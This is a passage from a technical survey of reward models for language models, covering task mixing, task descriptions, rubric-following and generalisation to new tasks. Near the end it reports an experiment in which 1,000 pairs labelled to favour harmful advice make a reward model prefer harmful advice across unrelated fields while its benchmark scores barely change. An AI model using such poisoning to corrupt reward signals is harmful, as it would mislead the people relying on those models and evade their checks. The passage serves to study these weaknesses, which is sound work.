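Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tested mixing at a much wider range of sizes in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, training pooled reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They varied the share of harmlessness data from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10, keeping the total at 42,000 comparisons. Models trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other. The two standards conflict, since refusing a dangerous request is harmless and refusing an ordinary one is unhelpful.

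Larger models were more accurate on both kinds of data, and their accuracy depended less on the mix. Bai and colleagues also kept the data fixed and changed the weight $\lambda$ on the harmlessness loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{helpful}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4 percent for the 13-million-parameter model but only 1.5 percent for the 52-billion-parameter one. Changing $\lambda$ would make no difference for an ideally flexible model that can tell the tasks apart, and the large model comes much closer to this ideal.

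Bai and colleagues suggest that the models may first identify the type of request and then apply the matching standard, and that larger models are better at this. This approach works without a task description because attempts to provoke harm usually look different from ordinary requests. A larger model would have no advantage with the request "Explain photosynthesis", because the wording is identical for the teacher and the examiner.

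Bai and colleagues mixed their data with comparisons of summaries, a task that didn't conflict with the others, and large models trained on the mixture did as well on each part as models trained on that part alone. The researchers had rewritten the summary data as conversations in which a person asks for a summary of an article, so the request identified the task.

The balance between tasks can still matter in recent models. In *RM-OPD* (2026), a single generative reward model judges mathematics, code and safety, and its training adjusts how much each field contributes. Without this adjustment, average accuracy fell from 73.9 to 70.4 percent on code and from 78.6 to 76.1 on safety, while mathematics stayed at about 86. The fall on code depends heavily on one benchmark, where accuracy dropped from 68.5 to 58.9 percent. That drop may amount to seven pairs, since the percentages match 50 and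 43 correct answers out of 73. The average on the other three code benchmarks fell by 1.4 points.

### Two conditioned models with opposite results

If a model trained on pooled tasks does worse than dedicated models, we can't infer whether a model conditioned on task descriptions would too. Two recent experiments compare conditioned and dedicated models on the same base model, with opposite results.

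*Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) uses ModernBERT, a small language model that learns by filling in missing words. The input contains an instruction, two answers and a final sentence with a blank, which the model fills with the number of the better answer. Pan trained separate models for chat, reasoning and safety, then one model on all their data. The shared model received a separate instruction for each task, chosen from a pool that included "Which response is more correct?" and "Which response is safer?" The table shows accuracy on RewardBench in percent.

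| Models | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated, 400 million parameters each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| Conditioned, 400 million parameters | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| Dedicated, 150 million parameters each | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |

The conditioned model scores 10.8 points lower on average than the dedicated models. It also scores lower on average than dedicated models less than half its size, although three of those together have slightly more parameters than it does. Pan also tried averaging the weights of the dedicated models, but the resulting model didn't do well on all three tasks. At this scale, naming the task in the input wasn't enough to prevent interference.

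Part of the gap may come from the training settings. Pan searched for the best settings for each model separately. The best 400-million-parameter chat model kept 26 layers frozen, while the best safety model froze only 7. The reasoning models also used DoRA, a variant of LoRA, which improved them a lot, but the shared model didn't use it. A shared model has to use one group of settings for every task, which gives dedicated models a practical advantage that is separate from any interference between the labels.

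The training data were also unbalanced, with about 65 percent of the pairs from chat, 20 percent from reasoning and 15 percent from safety. The shared model lost the least on chat, 7.8 points, compared with 14.5 on reasoning and 10.1 on safety, so a different balance might have narrowed the gap.

*Visual-ERM* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result with a much larger model. Its reward model is meant for training policies that look at a chart, table or vector graphic and write code to reproduce it. Software renders the code as an image, and the reward model, an 8-billion-parameter generative model, compares this image with the original. It lists the differences and rates the severity of each from 1 to 3, and a higher total means a lower reward. The reward model has a different prompt for each task, with its own list of error types, so the shared version is a conditioned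 model.

The next table gives F1 scores for how well the reported differences matched those in an expert-checked test set. An F1 score is high only when a model finds most of the real errors and reports few false ones.

| Training data | Charts | Tables | Vector graphics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 3.3 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| Charts | 40.1 | 17.2 | 11.3 |
| Tables | 17.1 | 53.6 | 14.1 |
| Vector graphics | 16.4 | 11.4 | 26.4 |
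| All three | 39.9 | 56.4 | 28.3 |

The shared model matched the dedicated one on charts and beat it by 2.8 points on tables and 1.9 on vector graphics. Its severity totals also agreed better with the correct totals on all three tasks. In the other rows, training on any one task improved the base model on both of the others, so the tasks evidently have skills in common, which might be why sharing helps. In Quan's experiment, by contrast, models trained on one kind of conversation scored within about 2 points of chance on the others.

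Liu and colleagues then used two of the reward models to train a policy on tables. The policy's average score across seven measures rose from 76.8 to 78.6 with the reward model trained only on tables, and to 79.5 with the shared one. The policy trained with the shared model scored higher on six of the measures and lower on the seventh (78.1 versus 79.4).

The shared reward model was trained on 340,000 examples, while the dedicated models had between 104,000 and 125,000 each. Liu and colleagues did not report results for dedicated models trained for as many steps as the shared one, so longer training could explain some of the gain. Wang and colleagues did match the number of steps in their comparison on images and videos, and the conditioned model still won by 5.9 to 17.1 points.

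Model size may explain part of the difference between these results, since Pan's models have 400 million parameters or fewer and the other two experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion. It can't explain all of it, because in Namgoong and colleagues' experiment, a 184-million-parameter model trained on five datasets without descriptions was only half a point worse than the five dedicated models.

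How much the tasks have in common probably also matters. Charts, tables and vector graphics are all judged by whether the copy looks like the original, so labels for one task are unlikely to make the model worse at another. Chat, reasoning and safety have less in common. We still don't have a comparison in which a large conditioned model and large dedicated models learn opposed standards, such as the child's and the examiner's, from the same answers.

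### What InternLM2's descriptions add

InternLM2's developers tested the effect of descriptions more directly, by training a 7-billion-parameter scalar model with and without them. Their full training set had up to 2.4 million preference pairs from many fields, and each field had its own system prompt (instructions placed before the rest of the input). The reward model started from a chat model already trained to follow instructions, so the developers expected it to follow the system prompts too.

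They also changed the loss, because easy pairs can dominate such a large and uneven dataset. If $P$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct choice, the new ranking loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = -\big(1-2\max(0,\,P-\tfrac12)\big)^{\gamma}\,\log P, \qquad \gamma = 2.$$

When the model orders a pair wrongly, $P$ is below one half and the loss is the usual $-\log P$. When $P$ is above one half, the loss is multiplied by an extra factor, which is 0.25 at $P = 0.75$ and 0.04 at $P = 0.9$. At $P = 0.9$, this reduces the loss from 0.105 to 0.004. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model orders wrongly or orders correctly with low confidence. With several fields in one dataset, this should also keep a large field of easy pairs from outweighing a smaller, harder one.

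A second term keeps every score $s$ between −5 and 5:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{penalty}} = -\big(\log(s+5)+\log(5-s)\big).$$

This penalty is lowest at a score of zero and grows without limit as scores approach −5 or 5. The developers added it, with a weight of 0.02, so that they wouldn't have to retune policy training for each new reward model. Like Eisenstein and colleagues' penalty, it also fixes the free constant in the scores, though only by convention.

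The developers trained the policy with PPO on about 200,000 requests from different fields. Before the reward model scored each answer, they put the system prompt for the request's field in front of the request and answer. The method therefore needs a field label for every training request, much as a set of separate reward models needs a rule for choosing between them.

The table shows the percentage of correct choices on six public datasets. The two helpfulness sets and the harmlessness set come from Anthropic. The mathematics set covers individual solution steps.

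| Test data | Without descriptions | With descriptions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, base set | 73.26 | 75.10 | 1.84 |
| Helpfulness, online set | 64.45 | 66.98 | 2.53 |
| Harmlessness | 72.48 | 73.19 | 0.71 |
| Summaries | 68.25 | 75.37 | 7.12 |
| Reddit replies | 69.24 | 75.76 | 6.52 |
| Mathematics steps | 72.11 | 77.18 | 5.07 |

Accuracy rises on every dataset, by 4 points on average, and the gains vary in a plausible way. Descriptions add little for harmlessness, where a dangerous request already shows which standard applies. They add much more for Reddit replies. Many Reddit questions could also appear in a helpfulness dataset, but Reddit's users may like a joke or a blunt opinion that a paid labeller would mark down. For mathematics, the system prompt may indicate that the answer is one step of a solution and shouldn't lose points for being incomplete, since the model hardly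 needs help recognising the subject.

The ablation includes no dedicated models, so it doesn't show whether one conditioned model can replace them. The published figures are compatible with any of three results for a model trained only on summaries. If it scored 75 percent, the descriptions would have removed essentially all the interference on that task. If it scored 80, sharing a model with other tasks would still be lowering the conditioned model's score a lot. If it scored 70, training on the other fields would be raising the conditioned model's score, and the dedicated model would be the worse choice.

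### Would a meaningless tag work as well?

The ablation also doesn't show what the model gained from the descriptions. Each field always had the same system prompt, so the model could have treated the prompt as an arbitrary label. Such a label was enough to stop tasks from interfering in the tiny photosynthesis model at the start of this section. A developer could test whether the words matter by training several reward models on the same data with different text in the input.

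| Text in the input | Information about the task |
|---|---|
| None | Only what the request and answers reveal |
| The same general instruction for every task | No more than with no text |
| A different meaningless tag for each task | Which task it is |
| Real descriptions, each assigned to the wrong task throughout | Which task it is, with misleading words |
| Real descriptions | Which task it is and what the standard means |

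The test should include the general instruction because adding any instruction can improve a language model's judgements. Xu and colleagues found this in untrained models, where a safety instruction with a worked example also raised accuracy on reasoning by 14 points. If a meaningless tag for each task did better than the general instruction, the gain would come from telling the tasks apart. If the real descriptions did better still, the further gain would come from their meaning. Comparing these results with those of a dedicated model trained for each task would show how much interference remained.

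Suppose this experiment gave 68 percent on summaries with the general instruction and 75 percent with either the tags or the real descriptions. The wording would have made no difference on that task, and a developer could save tokens by using short tags. This result seems most likely when every task has plenty of labels, because the model can learn what each tag stands for. With only a few hundred labels, a phrase such as "suits a young child" should have an advantage, since the base model has already learned something about children. A tag for a new standard is useless, because the model hasn't been trained on any labels for it.

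A fair tag should resemble a real description in length and in probability under the model. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) describes three kinds of control text for language models in general: nonsense sequences in which each token is about as probable as the corresponding token in the real instruction, Wikipedia passages with a similar overall probability, and instructions for other tasks, matched for probability and length. In a reward model experiment, each task would need to keep the same control text throughout training, or the model couldn't use it to identify the task.

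*CriticHack* (2026) describes a related robotics test, which changed the instruction after training instead of before it. The test used Robometer, a reward model that watches a video of a robot and rates how well it carried out a written instruction. Researchers rescored 3,584 attempts to open the middle of three drawers, changing only the instruction. Every score fell sharply when the instruction was unrelated, so Robometer wasn't ignoring the text. But when the instruction named the top drawer, the average score of attempts that had opened the middle drawer rose from 0.68 to 0.75. The average for attempts that had opened the top drawer hardly changed, going from 0.62 to 0.60.

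If Robometer used the name of the drawer, changing "middle" to "top" in the instruction should have lowered the scores of attempts that opened the middle drawer and raised the scores of those that opened the top one. The researchers measured this by subtracting each attempt's score under the top-drawer instruction from its score under the correct middle-drawer instruction. When they compared a successful attempt with one that opened the top drawer, the successful attempt had the larger difference only 19 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Robometer seems to use the instruction to recognise the general task of opening a drawer, as it could with a tag.

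*TOPReward* (2026) measured the same weakness across 20 robot tasks. It scored the end of each video under all 20 instructions and calculated what share of the rescaled total went to the correct pairings. Guessing would give 0.05. Robometer reached 0.149, while the paper's own method, which uses token probabilities from a general 8-billion-parameter model without any reward training, reached 0.420. Robometer had only 4 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward training, but it does show that a reward model trained on instructions can still distinguish them poorly.

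These tests can't replace the experiment with tags, because they don't show what Robometer would have learned from other text. But they suggest that the experiment's data should include videos whose labels change with the task description, such as one that counts as a success under "open the middle drawer" and a failure under "open the top drawer". Otherwise a model can do well by recognising the general task, and a tag may look as good as a real description.

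## Does the reward model follow the description it is given?

Robometer's scores changed when its instruction changed, but often in the wrong direction. Testing whether a reward model follows its description therefore requires checking which answer scores higher as well as whether the scores change.

Let the gap between two answers' scores again be $a+b$, where $a$ is the model's general preference and $b$ is the description's effect. Suppose $a = 1.0$ in favor of a detailed explanation of photosynthesis over a short one, and the words "suits a young child" add $b = -0.6$. The detailed explanation still wins by 0.4, so the model has responded to the description without following it. If $a$ were only 0.2, the same $b$ would put the short explanation ahead by 0.4. A model can therefore appear to follow a description in one test and ignore it in another, depending on how strongly it already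 preferred one of the answers.

### Pairs in which the better answer changes

Pitis and colleagues built a dataset in which the general preference between answers should be weak. For each request, which had no single correct answer, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two criteria that reasonable people might apply and two good answers, each better under a different criterion. The instructions ruled out criteria that were direct opposites and superficial ones such as level of detail or simplicity, so the teacher's and examiner's standards would probably not have qualified. The researchers started with 42,000 requests and kept 11,167 after GPT-4 Turbo checked its own proposals, with 1,000 of those set aside for testing. Each request gives two labelled examples, for a total of over 20,000.

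In one test example, the request is for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first criterion favours verified nutritional facts and history, and the second favours the economic impact on the food industry. One answer mentions vitamin C, manganese and the Canadian who first made the pizza in the 1960s, so it is better under the first criterion. The other discusses sales, menus and supply chains, so it is better under the second. A model that ignores the criterion picks the same answer both times and scores 50 percent. When the criteria were left out, all nine models tested scored between 49 and 53 percent.

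A second version of the data replaces each criterion with a scenario. For the pizza essay, the user is either a student finishing a nutrition project or one preparing for a business competition. The scenario never states the criterion, so the model has to infer what such a user would want.

The table shows the percentage of correct choices. The last column shows results on Multifaceted Bench, another team's test data, where the better answer also depends on the added text.

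| Model | Criteria | Scenarios | Multifaceted Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 7B reward model (Mistral) | 86.7 | 74.9 | 67.9 |
| The same, fine-tuned on reversals | 98.5 | 96.2 | 78.7 |
| Ordinary 2B reward model (Gemma) | 76.1 | 65.5 | 59.7 |
| The same, fine-tuned on reversals | 96.8 | 90.9 | 68.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, prompted | 85.0 | 74.5 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct, prompted | 92.5 | 81.1 | 68.7 |
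| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | 90.1 | 74.8 | 64.0 |
| People | 97.0 | 95.0 | – |

The ordinary Mistral model was trained on general preferences, but adding the criterion to its input raised its accuracy from 51 to 86.7 percent. It was built from a language model that could already follow instructions, and it evidently kept much of that ability through reward training. Every model was less accurate with scenarios than with criteria, but fine-tuning on reversals reduced the difference from 11.8 to 2.3 points for the Mistral model and from 10.6 to 5.9 for the smaller Gemma model.

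The researchers served as the human judges, on 100 examples of each kind, and scored 97.0 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 93.7 to 100. The fine-tuned model's 98.5 percent falls within that interval, so it doesn't show that the model judges better than people. GPT-4 Turbo was also at a disadvantage, because it rated each answer with a whole number and the researchers broke ties at random, while the other language models' ratings could be fractional.

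A bigger concern is that GPT-4 Turbo wrote both the training and the test data. Its answers can repeat the wording of the criterion, as one pizza answer does with the phrase "from an economic perspective", so the fine-tuned model may have learned to match words. Multifaceted Bench is a better test of a general skill because the model had not trained on it. The gains there are smaller but still substantial: 10.8 points for the Mistral model and 8.4 for the Gemma model.

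The reversals seem to matter more than the presence of criteria. Pitis and colleagues also fine-tuned the Mistral model on 40,000 examples from the Preference Collection, a dataset that supplies a criterion with every pair. In the matching test set, Preference Bench, the better answer is usually better even without the criterion. Training on the Preference Collection lowered accuracy on Multifaceted Bench from 67.9 to 64.1 percent. The reversal training used fewer examples, about 34,000, and about 13,000 of those were ordinary comparisons with a generic description. These results fit the earlier calculation, in which a pair whose label never flips does not teach the model the description's effect.

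The benefit is smaller on general benchmarks. The researchers wrote a one-sentence description for each part of RewardBench, such as "The response refuses to respond in a way that is dangerous." Adding these descriptions raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 83.8 to 87.1 percent and the ordinary Mistral model's from 81.8 to 83.3 percent. On a smaller set of human choices about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the gains were 3.2 and 1.4 points respectively. Most of these requests already show which standard applies.

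Chatbot Arena records real users' choices between two chatbots' answers, but not the standards behind those choices. GPT-4 therefore generated a description of each user's likely standard from the request and the two answers, which raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy by only 0.9 points, to 78.1 percent. When GPT-4 was also given the user's choice, its descriptions raised accuracy to 90.9 percent. A developer couldn't use those descriptions, since they partly reveal the choice the reward model has to predict. But the difference suggests that finding the right description was a bigger obstacle here than following it.

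### Instructions that go against ordinary quality

Both answers in a reversal pair are good, so even a slight sensitivity to the criterion can change the winner. Pitis and colleagues also tried two instructions that have to overcome a strong general preference. One is a request for bad examples, with the added line "You should give poor responses higher ratings." A model that follows it perfectly should reverse all its usual choices, so if it normally agrees with the labels 88 percent of the time, its agreement should fall to 12 percent.

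The other instruction describes a game of nonsense in which the answer should make no sense and the rating should be random. Random ratings would agree with the labels half the time, so the ideal score is 50 percent.

The table shows how often each model agreed with the ordinary labels on Preference Bench, in percent.

| Model | No added text | Reward bad answers | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 7B reward model (Mistral) | 89.4 | 50.5 | 80.8 |
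| The same, fine-tuned on reversals | 91.3 | 29.3 | 54.2 |
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | 95.0 | 71.1 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, prompted | 88.3 | 86.5 | 73.8 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct, prompted | 91.6 | 30.8 | 28.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | 85.4 | 30.9 | 49.3 |

Telling Llama 3 8B Instruct to reward bad answers changed its agreement by less than 2 points, although it had chosen correctly 85 percent of the time on the reversal data. Prometheus 2, an open model for grading by stated criteria, did little better, even after training on 300,000 examples that came with criteria. This is further evidence that such examples don't by themselves teach a model to follow a criterion that conflicts with its general preference.

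The fine-tuned model did best among the small models but fell far short of a full reversal, which would have meant 8.7 percent. On Chatbot Arena, its agreement fell only from 77.2 to 51.8 percent, compared with 35.2 percent for Llama 3 70B Instruct and 39.3 percent for GPT-4 Turbo. Every answer in its reversal training was good, so it was rarely trained to prefer a bad answer.

The nonsense results are harder to interpret because the two halves of the instruction conflict. A judge that acts on the first half will favour the less sensible answer and score below 50, which may be what happened with Llama 3 70B Instruct. A judge can also score 50 without rating at random. If GPT-4 Turbo gave both answers the same rating, the tie-breaking rule would produce that score.

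Few developers want a reward model that prefers bad answers, but many standards penalise something that people usually like. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) tested this milder conflict with Qwen3 models of several sizes, using some criteria that favoured the answer most people prefer and others that favoured the answer most people reject. Stating the criterion improved accuracy in both cases, but accuracy was consistently lower when the criterion favoured the unpopular answer. The paper attributes this to training that builds the majority's preferences into the model. For example, if most people in the training data liked detail, the model would be more likely to err when told to prefer a simple explanation of photosynthesis than when told to prefer a detailed one.

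A more recent test found an even weaker response. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of rubrics that shares its main title with the 2023 paper on grading prompts, used 1,000 conversations from the medical benchmark HealthBench. A language model rewrote each grading criterion to mean the opposite, while the conversation and the answer stayed the same. The verdict should have changed every time, but it changed for only 16.8 percent of the pairs with answers from Gemma and 32.2 percent of those with answers from Llama. Random verdicts would have changed about half the time. Some of the failures may come from faulty reversals, since a 7-billion-parameter model wrote them and the researchers checked them only by manual, qualitative review, but a great many would have to be faulty to explain figures this low.

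### A description of the user instead of the standard

A description of a user can apply to everything that user asks, unlike a criterion written for a single request. To test such descriptions, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write 20 user profiles. They dropped those that gave inconsistent choices and kept five that differed clearly from one another. GPT-4 Turbo then played each user and relabelled the 1,000 pairs of test answers. With the profile in its input, the model fine-tuned on reversals predicted 80.3 percent of these choices, compared with 70.7 percent for the ordinary Mistral model.

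A new user has no written profile, so the researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo infer one from a few of the user's choices. The table shows the fine-tuned model's accuracy with these inferred profiles.

| Profile in the input | Average over five users | User 3 | User 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8 | 31.3 | 53.0 |
| Inferred from 2 choices | 63.7 | 55.5 | 57.1 |
| Inferred from 8 choices | 69.6 | 66.9 | 60.1 |
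| Inferred from 32 choices | 76.2 | 76.4 | 60.5 |
| The original profile | 80.3 | 81.5 | 67.2 |

Two choices give 40 percent of the original profile's improvement, and 32 give 85 percent. The benefit is largest for users with unusual tastes. Without a profile, the model's general preferences were wrong for user 3 more than two thirds of the time, but two choices raised its accuracy above chance. User 5 was harder to describe, and a third of the predictions were wrong even with the original profile.

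Collecting 32 comparisons takes far less work than training a dedicated model for every user. But real people may be less predictable than these five simulated users, because the same language model wrote the profiles, made the choices and inferred the profiles from them. GPT-4 Turbo's ratings matched only 73.8 percent of the choices it had made in the role of the same users. This is probably because it compared both answers at length before choosing, but rated each answer separately and without any reasoning.

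Accuracy falls from 98.5 percent with criteria to 96.2 percent with scenarios and 80.3 percent with profiles. The profile figure isn't strictly comparable because the labels differ, but the order supports the researchers' conjecture of a smooth trade-off between finding the right context and judging the answers.

### Standards stated in the request

The models in those experiments date from 2024 or earlier. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested 24 configurations, many with newer models, and stated the preference in the request instead of a separate description. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. They also wrote four requests, each making one of the answers the best choice. When the task is to define armed robbery, for example, a request for a precise legal definition calls for the short, formal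 answer, and a request about a safety workshop for teenagers calls for the long, casual one.

A model that ignored the differences between the requests would score 50 percent on pairs, because each pair of answers appears twice, with a different answer correct each time. It would score 25 percent on picking the best of four answers. The strongest scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2 with 8 billion parameters, reached 70.0 percent on pairs and 49.2 percent on the best of four. If its errors on the three comparisons in each set of four were independent, 70 percent accuracy on pairs would give only 34 percent on the best of four, so its errors evidently cluster in certain sets.

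These scores are well below the 86.7 percent that an older 7-billion-parameter model reached on the reversal criteria, but the tests differ in difficulty. A criterion in the reversal data states which feature matters, while a request for a teenagers' workshop, like a scenario, only implies a style. Language models also wrote all the data, and some of the intended answers may be debatable even though the researchers inspected a fifth of the tasks by hand.

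Zhou and Li also wrote two paraphrases of every request and checked whether all three wordings produced the same ranking of the four answers.

| Model and method | Correct pairs | Best of four | Same ranking for all three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B, scalar | 70.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3, 235B, ranks all four at once | 69.8 | 49.3 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3, 235B, rates each answer separately | 58.1 | 34.6 | 40.0 |
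| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranks all four at once | 67.8 | 46.8 | 10.1 |

The largest Qwen3 model matched the 8-billion-parameter scalar model in accuracy, but its rankings were much less stable. Four answers can be ranked in 24 orders, so a small change in wording can easily change the ranking. Consistency is of little use without accuracy, since a model that ignored the request would be perfectly consistent. Still, if a developer uses generative rankings as rewards, some of the signal will probably depend on differences in wording that don't change the meaning.

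### Large changes in score can leave the ranking alone

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored the same answers with different requests, using the six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters described earlier and data from HelpSteer2, a set of human-rated answers. When an answer was paired with a random wrong request, its average score fell by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations, depending on the model. An answer scored higher with its own request than with any of four random ones 88 to 99 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. Requests for a related but different task also lowered the scores, by 1.1 to 2.6 standard deviations.

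The request clearly affects these models' scores, but the experiment doesn't show that it affects their rankings. A wrong request could lower the scores of both explanations of photosynthesis by three standard deviations without changing which one scores higher, since such a shift only changes the arbitrary constant $c(d,x)$. So a developer who changes a description and sees all the scores fall has learned very little about whether the model follows it. The useful test is whether the right answer's score rises relative to the other's.

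Paraphrases caused much smaller changes in the same experiment. They accounted for 1 to 5 percent of the variance in the scores, and for 3 percent with Skywork-Reward-V2. This is compatible with the RMGAP result, where the same model kept its ranking for only 58 percent of the rewordings. Three percent of the variance means a typical shift of $\sqrt{0.03}$, or 0.17 standard deviations. The scores of two good answers to one request can easily differ by less than that, and a single swap among the four answers counts as a new ranking.

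Formatting can also weaken a model's response to the text. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed the end-of-sequence marker, the penalty for a wrong request shrank by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations in four of the five models that use it. A reward model that seems to ignore its description may therefore just be getting input in a format it wasn't trained on.

### Stricter wording

Even when a model follows a description, the wording affects what it counts as a success. *CUARewardBench* (2025), by the Youtu-Agent Team, tests how well models judge computer-using agents, which carry out tasks by clicking and typing. Each model sees the task and the screenshots and decides whether the agent succeeded. Human annotators marked 139 of the benchmark's 272 recorded attempts as successes and 133 as failures.

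The comparison uses two published prompt templates. The looser one has the judge caption the screenshots and then decide whether the task was completed. The stricter one also has it look for redundant steps, find the first error and suggest corrections. The counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Judge and template | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Correct verdicts, percent |
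|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B, looser | 46 | 27 | 72.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B, stricter | 24 | 43 | 75.4 |
| GLM-4.5V 106B, looser | 39 | 10 | 82.0 |
| GLM-4.5V 106B, stricter | 22 | 32 | 80.1 |

The stricter template roughly halved the number of failures that the judges accepted, but it also made them reject many more successes. Overall accuracy rose by 2.6 points for one judge and fell by 1.9 for the other. Strict wording is useful if the accepted attempts will become training examples, because a false success would teach the agent a mistake. It is less useful if successes are rare and the developer needs to keep them. With a dedicated model, a developer can make a similar trade-off by changing the cut-off score, which allows more precise adjustment than rewording a prompt.

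The researchers also combined the two templates, taking three judgements of each attempt, two with the stricter template and one with the looser, and accepting a verdict only when all three agreed. Of the accepted verdicts, 89.8 percent of the "success" verdicts and 93.3 percent of the "failure" verdicts were right. About a third of the attempts were left without a verdict, and the researchers haven't tested the method in policy training.

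### When the description makes the judge worse

More guidance can also lower accuracy, even when the model follows it. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models write a rubric for each request and then judge the answers by it. When the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model used its own rubrics, its accuracy fell from 82.4 to 78.0 percent on RewardBench and from 57.0 to 50.6 percent on its harder successor, RewardBench 2.

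The quality of the rubrics explains much of this. When the same Qwen3 judge received rubrics from the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it scored 57.0 percent on RewardBench 2, the same as with no rubric, but its accuracy on following precise instructions rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent and its accuracy on safety fell from 69.6 to 53.4. DeepSeek-V4-Flash didn't benefit much from its own rubrics either, gaining 0.4 points on one benchmark and losing 1.7 on the other.

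Yue and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash classify samples of the small model's failures. The rubric lacked an important criterion in 34 percent of them and was rigid or misaligned in another 24 percent. The researchers attribute these flaws to the model writing the rubric from the request alone. A rubric for "Explain photosynthesis" might require the balanced equation but have no criterion that covers a false claim in one of the answers. Open Rubric System avoids this by writing its criteria with the answers available. Telling the judge to treat the rubric only as a reference didn't solve the problem.

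Using one set of instructions for a whole field worked much better. Yue and colleagues took 100 labelled cases from each field and had a stronger model draft several sets of instructions for judging them. They kept the set that gave the most accurate verdicts on those cases. This raised the small Qwen3 model's score on RewardBench 2 from 57.0 to 70.5 percent without changing its weights. The labels served a similar purpose to training data, since they determined which instructions were kept.

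Instructions written for one kind of task can make the reward model less accurate on another. With instructions for RewardBench 2's "focus" category, accuracy on factual questions fell by a relative 21 percent, from 52.2 percent to about 41 percent. Instructions for one kind of chat lowered accuracy on another kind by a relative 13 percent. A conditioned model therefore needs the right instructions for each request.

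Combining all the fields' instructions into one text doesn't help every judge. On a benchmark that mixes knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, a single set of instructions with a branch for each kind of task helped stronger judges but not the Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which did slightly worse in some cases. Yue and colleagues attribute the smaller models' results to the difficulty of following complex branches. They also found that two other small judges, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and RRM-7B, could do better with a short procedure than with the full instructions.

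## Can a reward model score a task it was never trained on?

A rating task can be new in different ways. Sometimes only the request is new, as when a model trained to pick explanations of photosynthesis that suit a young child has to do the same for explanations of volcanoes. Sometimes the standard is new but similar to one used in training, as when that model has to pick explanations that suit someone who is learning English. Sometimes the whole kind of rating is new, as when a model that has only compared explanations has to decide whether a summary contains claims that its source doesn't support, or find where an AI agent's work went wrong.

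A reward model trained for one task can score new requests only within that task. A model prompted with task descriptions can be given any description, but it may not follow it. A convincing test needs a description that was absent from training and labels that a model couldn't predict without using the description. Published tests usually meet the first requirement but often not the second.

### New requests under a familiar standard

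A reward model that has learned to prefer correct answers can still do poorly in a subject like law, where recognising a correct answer takes legal knowledge. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models judge legal answers, found that models trained on general preferences did poorly. The researchers then built about 39,000 legal preference pairs, mostly from judicial examination questions, to train a legal reward model.

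A preference can generalise far beyond the training data when the model already has the knowledge. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 on 1,000 pairs from a single field. Each pair contained sound advice and plausible but harmful advice of similar length, and the labels favoured the harmful advice. They trained a control model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the label favoured the politer one.

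The table shows how often each model scored harmful advice above sound advice, in percent. The original model never did.

| Field tested | Trained on harmful medical advice | Trained on harmful financial advice | Trained on polite medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 99 | 97 | 22 |
| Financial | 83 | 100 | 3 |
| Legal | 97 | 100 | 13 |
| Career | 86 | 98 | 9 |
| Home safety | 100 | 100 | 11 |
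| Relationships | 55 | 90 | 2 |
| Sports | 95 | 98 | 10 |
| Technology and security | 86 | 98 | 6 |

The reward model trained on medical advice preferred the harmful advice in 86.0 percent of pairs from the seven fields absent from training, and the one trained on financial advice did so in 97.3 percent. Different language models wrote the training and test pairs, so the reward models hadn't just learned one writer's style. The medical labels fitted both "prefer harmful medical advice" and "prefer harmful advice", and the model learned something close to the broader standard. If the labels favored sound medical advice instead, that preference could presumably carry over to legal and financial questions.

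A general benchmark might not reveal the fault. Overall accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 83.8 percent to 78.5 percent with the medical data and 79.0 percent with the financial data, but both results are still above the 77.9 percent of the unmodified Qwen version of the same reward model. The control model, trained only to prefer politeness, also changed more than its data would suggest. Its average gap between sound and harmful advice shrank from 37.1 to 3.0, and it ranked 9.5 percent of the pairs wrongly. A developer who specialises a reward model should therefore retest it on standards that the new data didn't cover.

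A conditioned model could learn to prefer something under one description and not under others, so a description might limit a preference to the cases it names. Puri and Prakash didn't test conditioned models. Some evidence suggests that a model trained to apply descriptions in one subject can also apply them in another. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge with 1.7 billion parameters that decides whether an answer meets a given rubric criterion. After training on science rubrics, it kept its criterion-level agreement on medical ones. Dialogue and safety-critical fields may still need extra calibration, according to the paper.

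### New standards from the same pool

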